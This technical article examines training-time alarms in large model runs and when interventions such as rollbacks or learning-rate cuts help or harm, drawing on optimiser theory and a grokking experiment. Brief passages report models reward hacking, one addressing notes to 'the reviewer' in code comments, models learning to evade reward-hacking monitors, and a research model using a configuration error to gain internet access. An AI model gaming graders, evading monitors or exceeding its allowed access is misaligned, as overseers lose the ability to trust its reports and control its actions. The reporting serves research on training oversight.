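# When Intervening on a Training-Time Alarm Makes the Run Worse

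## Training alarms and the responses open to a team

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, and the team watches measurements of the run for signs of trouble. When one crosses a limit, the team must decide whether to intervene. Suppose a language model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text, jumps from 2.1 to 3.4 at step 61,400. Ten steps later the loss is still above 3, and a monitor raises an alarm. The team can leave the run alone, because many such jumps pass by themselves. It can also go back to the copy it saved at step 61,250 and try again, or halve the learning rate, which makes the model change more slowly. If the jump was about to pass, going back throws away 160 steps of work, and the lower learning rate may hold back a healthy run for weeks. If the jump was the start of a collapse, which a run does not recover from without help, the training done while the team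 waits is wasted.

The team sees only the outcome of the response it chooses. This makes it hard to learn from experience which responses to an alarm help, which make no difference and which leave the run worse than doing nothing.

### The parts of a run

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In one training step, a program passes a batch of examples through the model, computes the loss and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate scales these shifts. The optimiser is the procedure that works them out, and it keeps running averages from earlier steps. A full checkpoint, or saved copy of the run, therefore holds this optimiser state as well as the weights.

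In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of openly released language models. The team pretrained the largest model for 450,000 steps and saved a checkpoint about every 250.

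### What an alarm consists of

An alarm combines a statistic computed from the run with a threshold and, usually, a persistence rule, which sets how many readings in a row must cross the threshold. *K2-V2* (2025), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models on an earlier model with 70 billion weights, describes a monitor that checks the loss over a window of recent steps. It fires only if the lowest loss in the window exceeds one threshold, which rules out a jump that has already subsided, and the highest exceeds a second, larger threshold, which rules out a mild plateau.

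*K2-Horizon* gives thresholds for the same design. The loss is normally near 0.9, and the strict test triggers when the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 on at least one of them. The monitor then relaunches the run from the last checkpoint before the flagged steps. A looser test, with a five-step window and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only sends a notification. A rule like this, which fixes the response to each alarm in advance, is a response policy.

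Requiring an alarm to persist before acting on it protects against noise but delays the response. *SOLAR* (2026), a method for adjusting the learning rate during pretraining, has an emergency trigger with no such requirement. It restores the latest safe checkpoint as soon as the loss after a single step exceeds a set multiple of the loss's moving average. This allows a quick response, but one odd batch of data can set off the trigger.

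A threshold can also become outdated when the training data changes. The K2-Horizon team changed its data mixture part-way through pretraining. The loss had averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps on the old mixture and averaged 1.10 over the first hundred steps on the new one. Under a fixed floor of 0.97, ordinary steps on the new data would have met the persistence condition, so the team warns that such thresholds need retuning when the loss shifts. Alternatively, a team can base its threshold on how many false alarms it will tolerate. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) uses the lowest threshold that gives no more than two false alarms per 10,000 updates. With thresholds set this way, several simple statistics of the loss gave warning of all 23 loss spikes in its experiment on small transformers.

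### Instability, transitions and unwanted behaviour

Loss monitors check for numerical instability, meaning a loss spike or a loss that is no longer finite. Instability is never wanted, so the only uncertainty is whether it will pass without intervention, and it often does. One spike in the largest K2-Horizon run raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. Half the spikes in the first phase of that run lasted four steps or fewer.

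Other alarms detect a transition, a stretch in which the model's behaviour or internal structure changes quickly, and this change may be welcome. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, built an alarm for grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early and generalises to new ones only much later. Their statistic is the error left over when a simple linear model is used to reproduce the recent movement of the network's confidence in correct answers. A high reading means that the outputs are reorganising, which is what the team wants in a run that is about to generalise. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when a new capability will appear within a particular run. Whether a team should stop a run because of such a forecast depends on the capability.

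Alarms about unwanted behaviour monitor what the model does, mostly during RL. The most common target is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 staff noticed a model in RL training addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The loss curve may look normal in such a case, because training is set up to increase reward and gaming the grader does that.

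### Measuring how good an alarm is

Ten invented runs are enough to define the usual measures. Four of them collapse and six do not.

| Run | Alarm at step | Collapse at step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4,600 | 600 |
| B | 7,200 | 7,300 | 100 |
| C | none | 5,100 | missed |
| D | 2,500 | 3,400 | 900 |
| E | 3,900 | none | false alarm |
| F | 6,000 | none | false alarm |
| G, H, I, J | none | none | – |

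The true-positive rate is the share of collapsing runs that set off the alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of the other runs that set it off, here two of six, or 33%. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the collapse, and its median in this table is 600. Three of the five alarms came before a collapse, and that proportion would drop if collapses were rarer.

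In tests by Wang and colleagues, alarm settings that caught more transitions also gave more false alarms. They used five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. With a threshold of ten times the run's baseline, held for two windows in a row, the alarm caught four of the five, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, and went off in six of the twelve. At five times the baseline and with no persistence rule, it caught all five, with a longer lead of 1,774 steps, but went off in eleven of the twelve. At twenty times, again without persistence, it caught two and went off falsely in three. The samples are tiny. The 95% interval for the 1,068-step lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps, and the same rule caught nothing on another set of random seeds. Wang and colleagues offer the statistic for locating transitions and say explicitly that it is not a rule for intervening.

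### From logging to changing the objective

The mildest response is to log the alarm and carry on. Alerting a person also leaves the run unchanged, but that person may misjudge the alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some flagged RL environments (the tasks and graders a model trains on) as false positives, so flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter policy. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

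Saving an extra checkpoint takes a little time and storage, and it preserves the state at the alarm, which routine clean-up might otherwise delete. The K2-Horizon team, for example, removes most older checkpoints and usually keeps one in every 5,000 steps. A pause is more disruptive because it leaves expensive hardware idle or delays the schedule. OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It paused training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

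In principle, pausing a run does not change what the model learns, provided the run resumes from its complete state. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that manage RL runs, in which a resumed run must recover the model, the optimiser, the step counter and, where available, the random-number state and the position in the data. The same machinery lets a team branch a run, which means training a copy from a checkpoint while the original continues unchanged. Branching requires extra computation. AutoRL records the parent run and checkpoint of every resumed run. Without this record, nobody could later reconstruct which history led to which model.

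A restart is the first of these responses that changes the run. It resumes from the latest checkpoint, while a rollback goes to an earlier one and so discards more training, though K2-V2 uses "roll back" for any return to a checkpoint. Restarts are routine after hardware failures. In one large RL run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a crash of the training job meant repeating at most two steps. After a loss alarm, unlike after a crash, the run is still going, and a restart replaces its current weights with older ones. *K2-Horizon* reserves "intervention" for deliberate human changes to configuration, data or code, but an assessment of harm has to count an automatic restart on a loss alarm as one too.

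Changes to the learning rate, the data or the objective have the broadest effects, because they affect every later step until somebody reverses them. A team can lower the learning rate temporarily or permanently. It can skip a suspect batch, alter the data mixture or withdraw a flawed RL environment. It can also change the objective, for instance by penalising any attempt that a monitor flags as reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors under such a penalty, so this response can make the alarm that prompted it less reliable.

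The ordering is rough because a rollback of several thousand steps may well set a run back more than a brief cut in the learning rate, and because teams often combine responses.

### Helped, failed to help, did harm

An intervention made a run worse only if a comparable run without it did better. The cleanest comparison is between two runs that are identical up to the alarm and differ afterwards only in the response. Suppose the team at step 61,400 had copied its run, halved the learning rate in one copy and left the other alone. The cut helped if the copy with the lower learning rate ends up better, and did harm if it ends up worse. If the two end up about equal, the cut didn't help, whether both recovered or both collapsed. The result also depends on when the team compares them, since a response can stabilize the loss within a hundred steps and still leave a weaker model at the end.

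*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) applies the same logic to AI agents carrying out tasks, rather than to training. A "recovery" is a task on which the agent fails without intervention but succeeds with it, and a "disruption" is the reverse. One set of paired runs produced 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so intervening lost more tasks than it saved. The harm was concentrated where agents mostly succeeded without intervention, as one would expect, since an intervention cannot rescue a run that would have succeeded anyway.

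A response can fail even when the alarm is correct. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), a study of collapse in training with low-precision arithmetic, reports that cutting the learning rate tenfold did not prevent divergence, while a more targeted fix applied at the same step restored healthy training. The alarm was correct in both cases. The learning-rate cut did not help, but calling it harmful would require showing that the run did worse with it than with no response.

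Never intervening is also a hard baseline to beat. *RESCUE* (2026) judged alarms on robot-control models by the results of acting on them. On its main tests with strong robot policies, no real monitor showed better results than never intervening. Some monitors beat an alarm that fired at random, but so did a decoy deliberately built backwards.

Recovery after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention worked unless there is an untreated run for comparison. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes an experiment that trained small networks in pairs, with the same starting weights and data order, over 20 random seeds. At step 120, the experiment multiplied the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, by 300 for ten steps. In one run of each pair, a controller rejected the damaging updates and restored the last good weights and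 optimiser state. Those runs had a smaller jump in loss and recovered sooner. The untreated runs also recovered, but slowly and unevenly. The controller helped, at least against this artificial and very severe shock, but someone who saw only the treated runs would have credited it with the whole recovery.

Chance can also make an intervention look effective when it isn't. Near step 199,555 of its first phase, the largest K2-Horizon model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there and one did not. If an engineer had lowered the learning rate just before the attempt that didn't spike, the change would have seemed to fix the problem. A single pair of twin runs can mislead for the same reason, so an experimenter needs several pairs.

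When a team responds to an alarm in several ways at once, it is hard to tell what effect each response had. After seeing signs of reward hacking in February, Anthropic rolled its run back by three days and also changed the training environments to keep the model from learning the same habits again. Both steps were sensible, but the company doesn't describe a run that continued with neither change, or one with only the rollback, so its account doesn't show the effect of each step. Such comparisons are expensive at this scale, because a run without the changes costs as much to train as the run it is compared with.

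## How changing a running optimiser can unsettle it

A team that cannot run a comparison without the intervention has to predict the intervention's effect, and optimiser theory gives a reason for caution. The optimiser carries averages from earlier steps, and the weights have settled into a region that suits the current learning rate. A sudden change to the learning rate, the batch or the saved state can therefore disturb training, even when the change seems careful.

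### What AdamW carries from step to step

Many teams train large language models with AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam. At each step it takes the gradient g for every weight θ, meaning the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and makes three updates:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η(m / (√v + ε) + λθ)

Here m is a running mean of the gradients, v is a running mean of their squares, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, λθ, is weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero. Because AdamW divides m by √v, a weight with large gradients moves about as far per step as a weight with small ones. Both averages start at zero, so AdamW scales them up during the first steps to compensate.

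Old gradients fade from the two averages at very different rates. With β₁ at its usual 0.9, a gradient's share of m halves every 6.6 steps. Its share of v halves every 693 steps with β₂ at the default of 0.999, but every 13.5 steps at 0.95, a common setting for large language models. Old updates persist longest in the weights. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, weight decay takes about 23,000 steps to halve an old update's contribution, and halving the learning rate doubles that time.

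Updates can become too large when m reacts to a change in the gradients much faster than v does. Suppose every gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that m and √v are both 1, and then the gradients jump to 10 and stay there. After ten steps, m is 10 − 9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 6.9. With β₂ at 0.999, v is 100 − 99 × 0.999¹⁰, or about 2.0, so √v is about 1.4. The update is then 6.9 / 1.4, about 4.9 times its normal size. With β₂ at 0.95, v has reached 41 and the update is only 1.1 times its normal size.

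| Steps after the jump | m | Update, β₂ = 0.999 | Update, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 × normal | 0.8 × normal |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.8 × normal | 1.0 × normal |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.9 × normal | 1.1 × normal |
| 20 | 8.9 | 5.2 × normal | 1.1 × normal |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.1 × normal | 1.0 × normal |

With the longer memory, the updates are still three times too large a hundred steps later.

### The stability limit

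Whether an oversized step does damage depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move. Plain gradient descent keeps no averages and subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient from the weights. For example, on the curve L(x) = ½ax², the curvature is a and the gradient is ax, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. While ηa is below 2, x shrinks towards the minimum. Above 2, every step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. The limit on curvature is therefore 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a curvature of 20. A learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and converges, while 0.11 gives −1.2 and diverges.

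The loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest one matters most. Cohen and colleagues trained small networks using the full dataset at every step and found that the largest curvature usually rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered there. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches. They call this the edge of stability. On a quadratic, training would diverge once the curvature exceeded 2/η. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains that in a real network, the oscillations can push the curvature back down.

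Cutting the learning rate therefore also lets the curvature rise, because the old rate was holding it down. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained at a rate of 0.01, for which the curvature limit is 200, until the curvature reached that limit. At step 6,000 they cut the rate by a third, which raised the limit to 300. The curvature began to climb at once and stopped only when it reached the new limit.

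If they had restored the old rate of 0.01 at a curvature of 300, ηa would have been 3 and the factor −2. Any displacement in the sharpest direction would have doubled at every step and grown about a thousandfold in ten, unless the curvature fell first. If the cut had been brief and the curvature had reached only 210, the factor would have been −1.1 and the displacement would have grown about 2.6-fold in ten steps. A temporary cut therefore becomes riskier to reverse the longer it lasts. The team might also mistake the resulting spike for a return of the original problem and be tempted to cut the rate again.

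Raising the learning rate slowly gives the curvature time to fall. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) increased the rate over 40,000 steps while training two translation models, and the curvature fell along with the stability limit. One of the two models still failed late in the increase, so returning to a higher rate gradually does not always prevent failure.

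### Adam's version of the limit

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, so its stability depends on the curvature after the same division, called the preconditioned curvature. The stability limit is 2(1 + β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η when β₁ is 0.9. In full-batch experiments by Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, the preconditioned curvature usually settled at this limit. It tended to stay lower with the smaller batches used in ordinary training.

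Adam can also restore stability in a way that plain gradient descent cannot, because v can grow. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, analyse this as negative feedback. Above the limit, the gradients grow, which raises v and shortens the steps; below it, the reverse happens. They prove versions of this for simple quadratic functions and observe the pattern in networks up to GPT-2 medium, a language model with about 350 million weights. In their experiments, the curvature along the gradient stays near the limit, but the largest curvature in any direction can be well above it, so an alarm on the largest curvature would go off in many healthy runs.

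This feedback takes time, and a change of settings can take effect before it responds. If a team halves Adam's learning rate, waits for the run to return to the edge of stability and then restores the old rate in one step, the preconditioned curvature is twice the limit. Unless the run moves to a flatter region, √v has to double to bring the curvature back to the limit, so v has to quadruple. With β₂ at 0.999, v responds slowly, and the gradients may have to grow a great deal before it quadruples.

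Changing the batch size can have a similar effect. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the batch size during training and multiplies the learning rate by √2 when the batch doubles. Short loss spikes appeared at some of these changes. The paper attributes them to the lag in v, which still reflects the old conditions when the learning rate rises, putting the run over the limit for a few steps. A run already at the limit would exceed it by 41%. The larger batch alone would not do this, because averaging over more examples reduces gradient noise and an outdated v would then make the steps too small, but the sudden rise in the learning rate has a larger effect.

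Every spike they observed passed within a few steps without intervention, which fits their β₂ of 0.95. They never more than doubled the batch size in one change, to limit what they call "optimizer shock". The models were fairly large, at 3 to 32 billion weights, but the runs were short, with at most 328 million tokens (word pieces). They also infer the explanation from theory, since they report no runs that changed the batch size and the learning rate separately. In practice, a sensitive alarm may respond to a spike that the monitoring team's own adjustment has just caused.

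### Why a lower learning rate may only postpone a spike

Adam can cross the limit even when nobody changes a setting. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace many spikes to periods when some gradients become small as the model learns. During these periods, v decays and the preconditioned curvature rises. When the curvature crosses the limit, the gradients start to grow, but they are still tiny compared with the earlier gradients recorded in v, so v keeps falling and the instability gets worse. In their simplest example, a single weight on a quadratic curve with β₂ at 0.99, the curvature crossed the limit at step 782 but v did not start rising until step 845. With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, v responded quickly enough to the growing gradients that the run only oscillated.

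In the same example, the value of √v at which a spike began was proportional to the learning rate, so after the rate is halved, √v has to fall to half its previous level, and v to a quarter, before the next spike. When gradients are negligible, v falls by 0.1% a step at a β₂ of 0.999, and this takes about 1,390 steps. At a β₂ of 0.95 it takes 27. The cut delays the next spike but does not by itself stop the decay. Bai and colleagues prove a related result for a single weight without momentum. They show that if β₂ is close enough to 1, a learning rate that declines smoothly as a power of the step number cannot keep the run stable at every step. This is a reason to expect that some cuts will not help, but it does not show that cuts do harm. A tenfold cut failed to help in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, where the trouble came from low-precision arithmetic.

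Their results favour changes aimed at v. In a language model with 187 million weights, training with a lower β₂ produced fewer spikes. In a two-layer network, raising ε to 0.1 just as a spike began removed it, because the larger constant keeps the steps small when v is low. The benefit may have been slight, since the run without this change resumed its descent 22 steps later. Tracking curvature in models much larger than 200 million weights takes a lot of compute, and they leave it to future work.

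*Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) attributes the spikes instead to how the network is initialised. In their analysis, common ways of initialising a transformer, the standard design for language models, make the numbers that represent the input words too small, which allows sudden bursts in the gradients. Their standard model with 1.7 billion weights spiked early, and its loss exploded at around step 13,000. Versions that rescaled or normalised those numbers avoided the spikes. If they are right, lowering the learning rate mid-run does not remove the cause. The two accounts can both be true, and Bai and colleagues expect the shape of the loss and the behaviour of v to interact in large models.

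### What a rollback restores

A rollback from a full checkpoint restores both averages along with the old weights. This can help because a gradient spike may affect v for a long time. *SPAM*, which introduces a modified version of Adam, reports that gradient spikes can reach 1,000 times the typical size. In AdamW with β₂ at 0.999, one such gradient raises √v about 32-fold. Even if every later gradient is normal, the affected weight still moves at half its usual pace about 5,800 steps later. Many teams clip large gradients, which limits the damage, and a rollback to a point before the spike removes it.

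Rolling back a run restores the conditions that produced the spike. If the weights, optimiser averages and data order are the same and the computation is exactly repeatable, the run will fail again at the same step. On a large cluster, small differences in rounding may let the run avoid the spike, although five of six attempts to get past one K2-Horizon spike failed at the same place.

Teams therefore often skip the data that came just before the spike. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with 162 million weights in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. Their rule skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and returned the optimiser to its state one or two steps earlier. More spikes soon followed. They also note that the team behind PaLM, a large Google language model, replayed the same batches from different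 checkpoints and did not reproduce its spikes, which suggests that the data sets off a spike only when the model is already vulnerable.

The trigger for a spike can be very specific. At the peak of one spike, the model's worst prediction had a loss of 610, and replacing one word before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. A rerun on slightly different data can easily miss such a trigger while being just as unstable.

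In another test, Chen and colleagues left out the tokens with extreme losses, as few as 0.2% of the total. The major spikes disappeared, but the training loss ended up higher than in the run that kept those tokens. The models in these tests lacked a learnable scaling that many current models have, and adding it prevented the fast spikes in all five matched pairs of runs.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint may not fix a slow failure, because the checkpoint may already contain the fault. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, and one run at a high learning rate looked healthy for most of training before it deteriorated permanently. In such runs, the raw scores the model gives to possible next words drift upwards for a long time. In companion tests on smaller models, rounding errors grew by orders of magnitude before the loss began to rise. Going back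 a few hundred steps would return the run to weights that had already drifted. The remedies that worked, such as computing the output layer at higher precision, were in place from the start of training. Chen and colleagues provoked these failures with unusually high learning rates in models of at most 1.4 billion weights, and they caution that spikes in larger models may behave differently.

A team can also keep the old weights and clear the averages, which avoids an exact replay but disturbs the run in another way. If AdamW restarts its early-step correction, the first update moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In a settled run, where gradients mostly change sign from one batch to the next, m is typically only about 0.23 times √v, so the first step after the reset is more than four times the normal size, in a direction that depends on a single batch.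 If the software clears the averages but keeps the old step count, the correction stays off, and the first update is 3.2 times the learning rate with β₂ at 0.999 but 0.45 times with β₂ at 0.95.

A reset can still be worthwhile when the averages are the problem, which is why *SPAM* builds resets of m into the optimiser. A low learning rate for the first steps after a reset would reduce the disruption.

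### Spikes that do no harm, or some good

All of these interventions make sense only if the spike is worth preventing. Takase and colleagues hold that spikes make language models worse and sometimes ruin them. Bai and colleagues found a wider range of outcomes in a small transformer trained on 1,800 examples. After some spikes, training and test loss resumed falling. After spikes they call benign, a model that had overfitted its training examples began to do much better on the test set. After malignant spikes, the training loss recovered but the test loss stopped improving. Neither loss recovered after catastrophic spikes.

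These comparisons look at the same run before and after a spike, so they do not prove that the spike caused the change. An overfitted model might have improved later without one. The 2022 experiments of Cohen and colleagues give some indirect support to the idea that instability can be useful. At a larger learning rate, their network escaped instability by moving to a flatter region, whereas at a smaller rate v grew and the network moved into sharper regions. Their image classifiers also generalised better when trained at higher rates. If this carries over to large language models, which none of these studies tested, a team that cuts the learning rate at every sign of instability could end up with a smoother loss curve but a weaker model.

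An alarm based on curvature would not help the team choose. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the curvature along the gradient exceeded the stability limit in all four kinds of spike, and they could not yet explain why some spikes are benign and others malignant.

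## A small experiment in which acting on the alarm sometimes stopped learning

Curvature could not separate harmless spikes from damaging ones. Similarly, an alarm for transitions detects that a model is changing quickly, but the change may be the one the team wants. Wang and colleagues tested acting on such an alarm by having a program halve the learning rate when their grokking alarm went off. The model still learned to generalise in nine of the ten runs, but not in the other.

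### A task that networks learn late

The task is addition modulo 97. Each network takes two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 9,409 such sums. The networks trained on 40% of them, about 3,760, and were tested on the rest. A network can get every training sum right by memorising the answers, but for sums it has never seen it needs a method that works on any pair.

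The networks were two-layer transformers, trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 for at most 6,000 steps. How soon they generalised depended heavily on the weight decay, λ. With λ = 1, they memorised the training data first and reached 99% test accuracy, the study's threshold for the onset of grokking, at step 3,398 on average. With λ = 2, they reached it by about step 1,528 without a long period of memorisation, so the study's test of the alarm excluded those runs. With no weight decay, some runs needed more than 500,000 steps.

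In this study, "did not grok" means did not grok within 6,000 steps. Some runs counted as false alarms might have generalised later.

### How the program computes the alarm

Every two steps, the program gives the network the same 100 training sums and records the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each correct answer. A probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. The program then reduces the 100 values to 19 quantiles, from the 5% point to the 95% point. The quantiles distinguish a network that gives every correct answer a fairly high probability from one that gives half of them a probability near 1 and the rest a low probability, whereas the average could be the same for both.

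The program next divides training into windows of 500 steps. Within each window, it fits a linear rule that predicts the next set of quantiles from several preceding ones, and keeps the rule's ten leading patterns. Starting from the first readings in the window, it uses this simplified rule to reconstruct the rest. The alarm statistic is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the readings:

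error = √(Σ‖actual − reconstructed‖²) / √(Σ‖actual‖²)

The error is near 0 when the network's confidence drifts steadily and predictably. The main alarm rule fires when the error stays above ten times the run's own baseline for two windows in a row.

The threshold is relative because the size of the error is not very informative by itself. Runs without weight decay had the highest peak errors, about 0.78 on average, but did not grok in time. Runs with λ = 1 peaked at about 0.63, so a typical one could set off the alarm only if its baseline was below roughly 0.06. The windows are also long for this task, since two of them cover 1,000 steps and grokking usually began before step 4,000.

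### How often the alarm was right

On the held-out runs, the alarm fired on four of the five that grokked and six of the twelve that did not. The exact 95% intervals are wide, at 28% to 99.5% for the true-positive rate and 21% to 79% for the false-positive rate. Ten runs chosen at random from the seventeen would include at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time. The alarm never fired on the second set of 16 runs, so across both sets it fired on four of the ten runs that grokked and six of the 23 that did not.

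The median lead of 1,068 steps excludes one of the five grokking runs, in which the alarm went off after onset. Including that run reduces the median to 574. The published medians and intervals imply that the other four leads were about 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps, and that the late alarm came about 226 steps after onset. A response triggered by this alarm would therefore reach some runs long before they generalise and others when they already have.

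The underlying score was better than this threshold suggests. When Wang and colleagues ranked the held-out runs by alarm score, a grokking run came above a non-grokking one 93% of the time, with an interval of 75% to 100%. However, on another pool of 22 runs, a much simpler statistic, the total size of the weights, ranked grokking runs above the others 98% of the time. A run's highest reconstruction error did so only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two figures for the reconstruction error, 93% and 41%, come from different scoring methods, so they are not directly comparable. The reconstruction error is also meant to show when a run will grok, whereas the size of the weights shows which runs are likely to grok.

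### Are networks fragile during the transition?

One reason to be careful about acting on the alarm is that the network may be easier to disrupt while it is changing. To test this, Wang and colleagues took runs with λ at 1 and added random noise to the weights, in proportion to each weight's size. They added the noise during windows of high reconstruction error in four runs and during windows of low reconstruction error in five. Then they measured how much the accuracy of the disturbed and undisturbed runs differed over the next 1,000 steps.

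With 1% noise, the average gap was 0.090 in high-error windows and 0.029 in low-error windows, a ratio of about three. With 0.5% noise, the gaps were 0.107 and 0.034, again a ratio of about three. But the gaps were larger with less noise in both kinds of window, which suggests that chance considerably affected these averages over four or five runs.

The comparison is also biased. Test accuracy climbs steeply near the transition, so even a short delay produces a large gap. If accuracy rises by 80 percentage points and the noise delays the rise by 110 steps, the average gap over 1,000 steps is 0.8 × 110 / 1,000, or about 0.09. The same delay during a flat stretch would produce almost no gap. The measured fragility may therefore be mostly a short delay that occurred while accuracy was rising steeply.

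The noise ruined two runs permanently, one in a high-error window near the transition and one in a low-error window very early in training. Wang and colleagues treat the early failure as a separate kind of instability. That may be right, but one failure in each kind of window isn't enough to show that permanent damage is more likely during a transition.

They also checked whether the reconstruction error was just a stand-in for the size of the weights. When they added four runs and regrouped all the runs by weight size, the order reversed, and windows with large weights deviated only 0.41 times as much as windows with small ones. So fragility, as they measured it, was associated with high reconstruction error and not with large weights. But a network that is sensitive to random noise is not necessarily sensitive to a lower learning rate.

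### Halving the learning rate at the alarm

The intervention test compared three rules, with ten runs for each and λ set to 1. One rule halved the learning rate when the alarm went off, one at step 4,000, and one at a random step within a fixed range. One run under the alarm rule did not grok. The other 29 runs did, and none of the rules reliably made grokking happen sooner.

| Time of the halving | Runs | Did not grok | Exact 95% interval for the failure rate |
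|---|---|---|---|
| At the alarm | 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| At step 4,000 | 10 | 0 | 0% to 30.8% |
| At a random step | 10 | 0 | 0% to 30.8% |

This is weak evidence that the alarm rule is more dangerous than the other two. If one of the thirty runs was going to fail whatever the rule, it had a one in three chance of being in the alarm group. The true failure rate under the alarm rule could be well under 1% or above 40%, and the intervals for all three rules overlap almost completely.

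The halving at step 4,000 is also a poor comparison. It came on average 773 steps after onset, when the networks had already generalised, so in most of those runs it could not have prevented grokking. If training stopped 1,000 steps after a run reached 99% test accuracy, as in the study's standard set-up, the lower rate applied for only about 230 steps in an average run. The random halvings that came before onset are a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't report how many there were.

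Some runs under the alarm rule may have had no early intervention either. The alarm never fired on one set of random seeds, and in a smaller test on four grokking runs it fired before onset in only two. If it fired before onset in, say, five of the ten runs, the failure rate among runs that the halving could have affected was one in five.

Every group in this test had its learning rate halved, so the closest comparison is the study's ordinary runs with λ at 1, which generally grokked within 6,000 steps. Those runs were not matched to the treated ones, so one failure in ten only hints that halving the learning rate at the alarm caused harm. The test does give good reason to say that the halving did not help. Wang and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, that monitoring "does not directly imply beneficial control".

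### Was the failed run delayed or lost?

The study describes the failure as prevented grokking, but it reports no training of that run beyond step 6,000, so the run might still have grokked later, for example at step 6,500.

One reason to expect a delay is that halving the learning rate in AdamW also halves the weight decay per step, in these runs from 0.1% of each weight to 0.05%. Over 1,068 steps, if no gradients act on it, an old weight shrinks to 34% of its size under the original setting but only to 59% under the halved one.

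This matters because weight decay seems to drive grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, treat the wait as the time needed to shrink the large weights of a memorising network to the size at which it generalises. Their formula for the number of steps between memorising and generalising is:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V is the sum of the squared weights. V_mem is its value when the network has memorised the training examples, and V* is its value when the network generalises. The constant κ, about 0.24 for the one-layer transformers tested, corrects for AdamW shrinking the weights more slowly than weight decay alone would. With its constants set from one configuration, the formula predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings, with an average error of 17.7%. The learning rate η is in the denominator, so halving it should double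 the delay, and the measured delays were almost exactly inversely proportional to η.

An earlier paper by the same group, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found the same inverse relation with both the learning rate and weight decay in 293 runs. Because the two papers share authors and tasks, this result adds less support than a replication by another group would. Both papers compare runs with different learning rates, and neither halves the rate part-way through a run.

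If halving the rate doubles the remaining wait, a run that would have grokked at step T, and whose alarm came L steps earlier, would instead grok at step T + L. For the runs of Wang and colleagues, an average onset of 3,398 and a lead of 1,068 give step 4,466, well within the limit. The same onset with the longest lead, 2,426, gives step 5,824, only just within it. With that longest lead, a run whose onset was one standard deviation later than average, at 3,759, would grok at step 6,185 and count as a failure, so one such run in ten would not be surprising.

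The delay could also be shorter than this. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports how long transformers took to learn addition at different levels of weight decay, with three runs at each level and a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. They needed about 13,300 steps with λ at 1.0, 16,300 at 0.5, 45,200 at 0.2 and 98,000 at 0.1. Halving λ from 1.0 to 0.5, which matches the halved decay in the intervention test, added only 22% to the time, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubled the time. However, halving the learning rate also slows the gradient updates.

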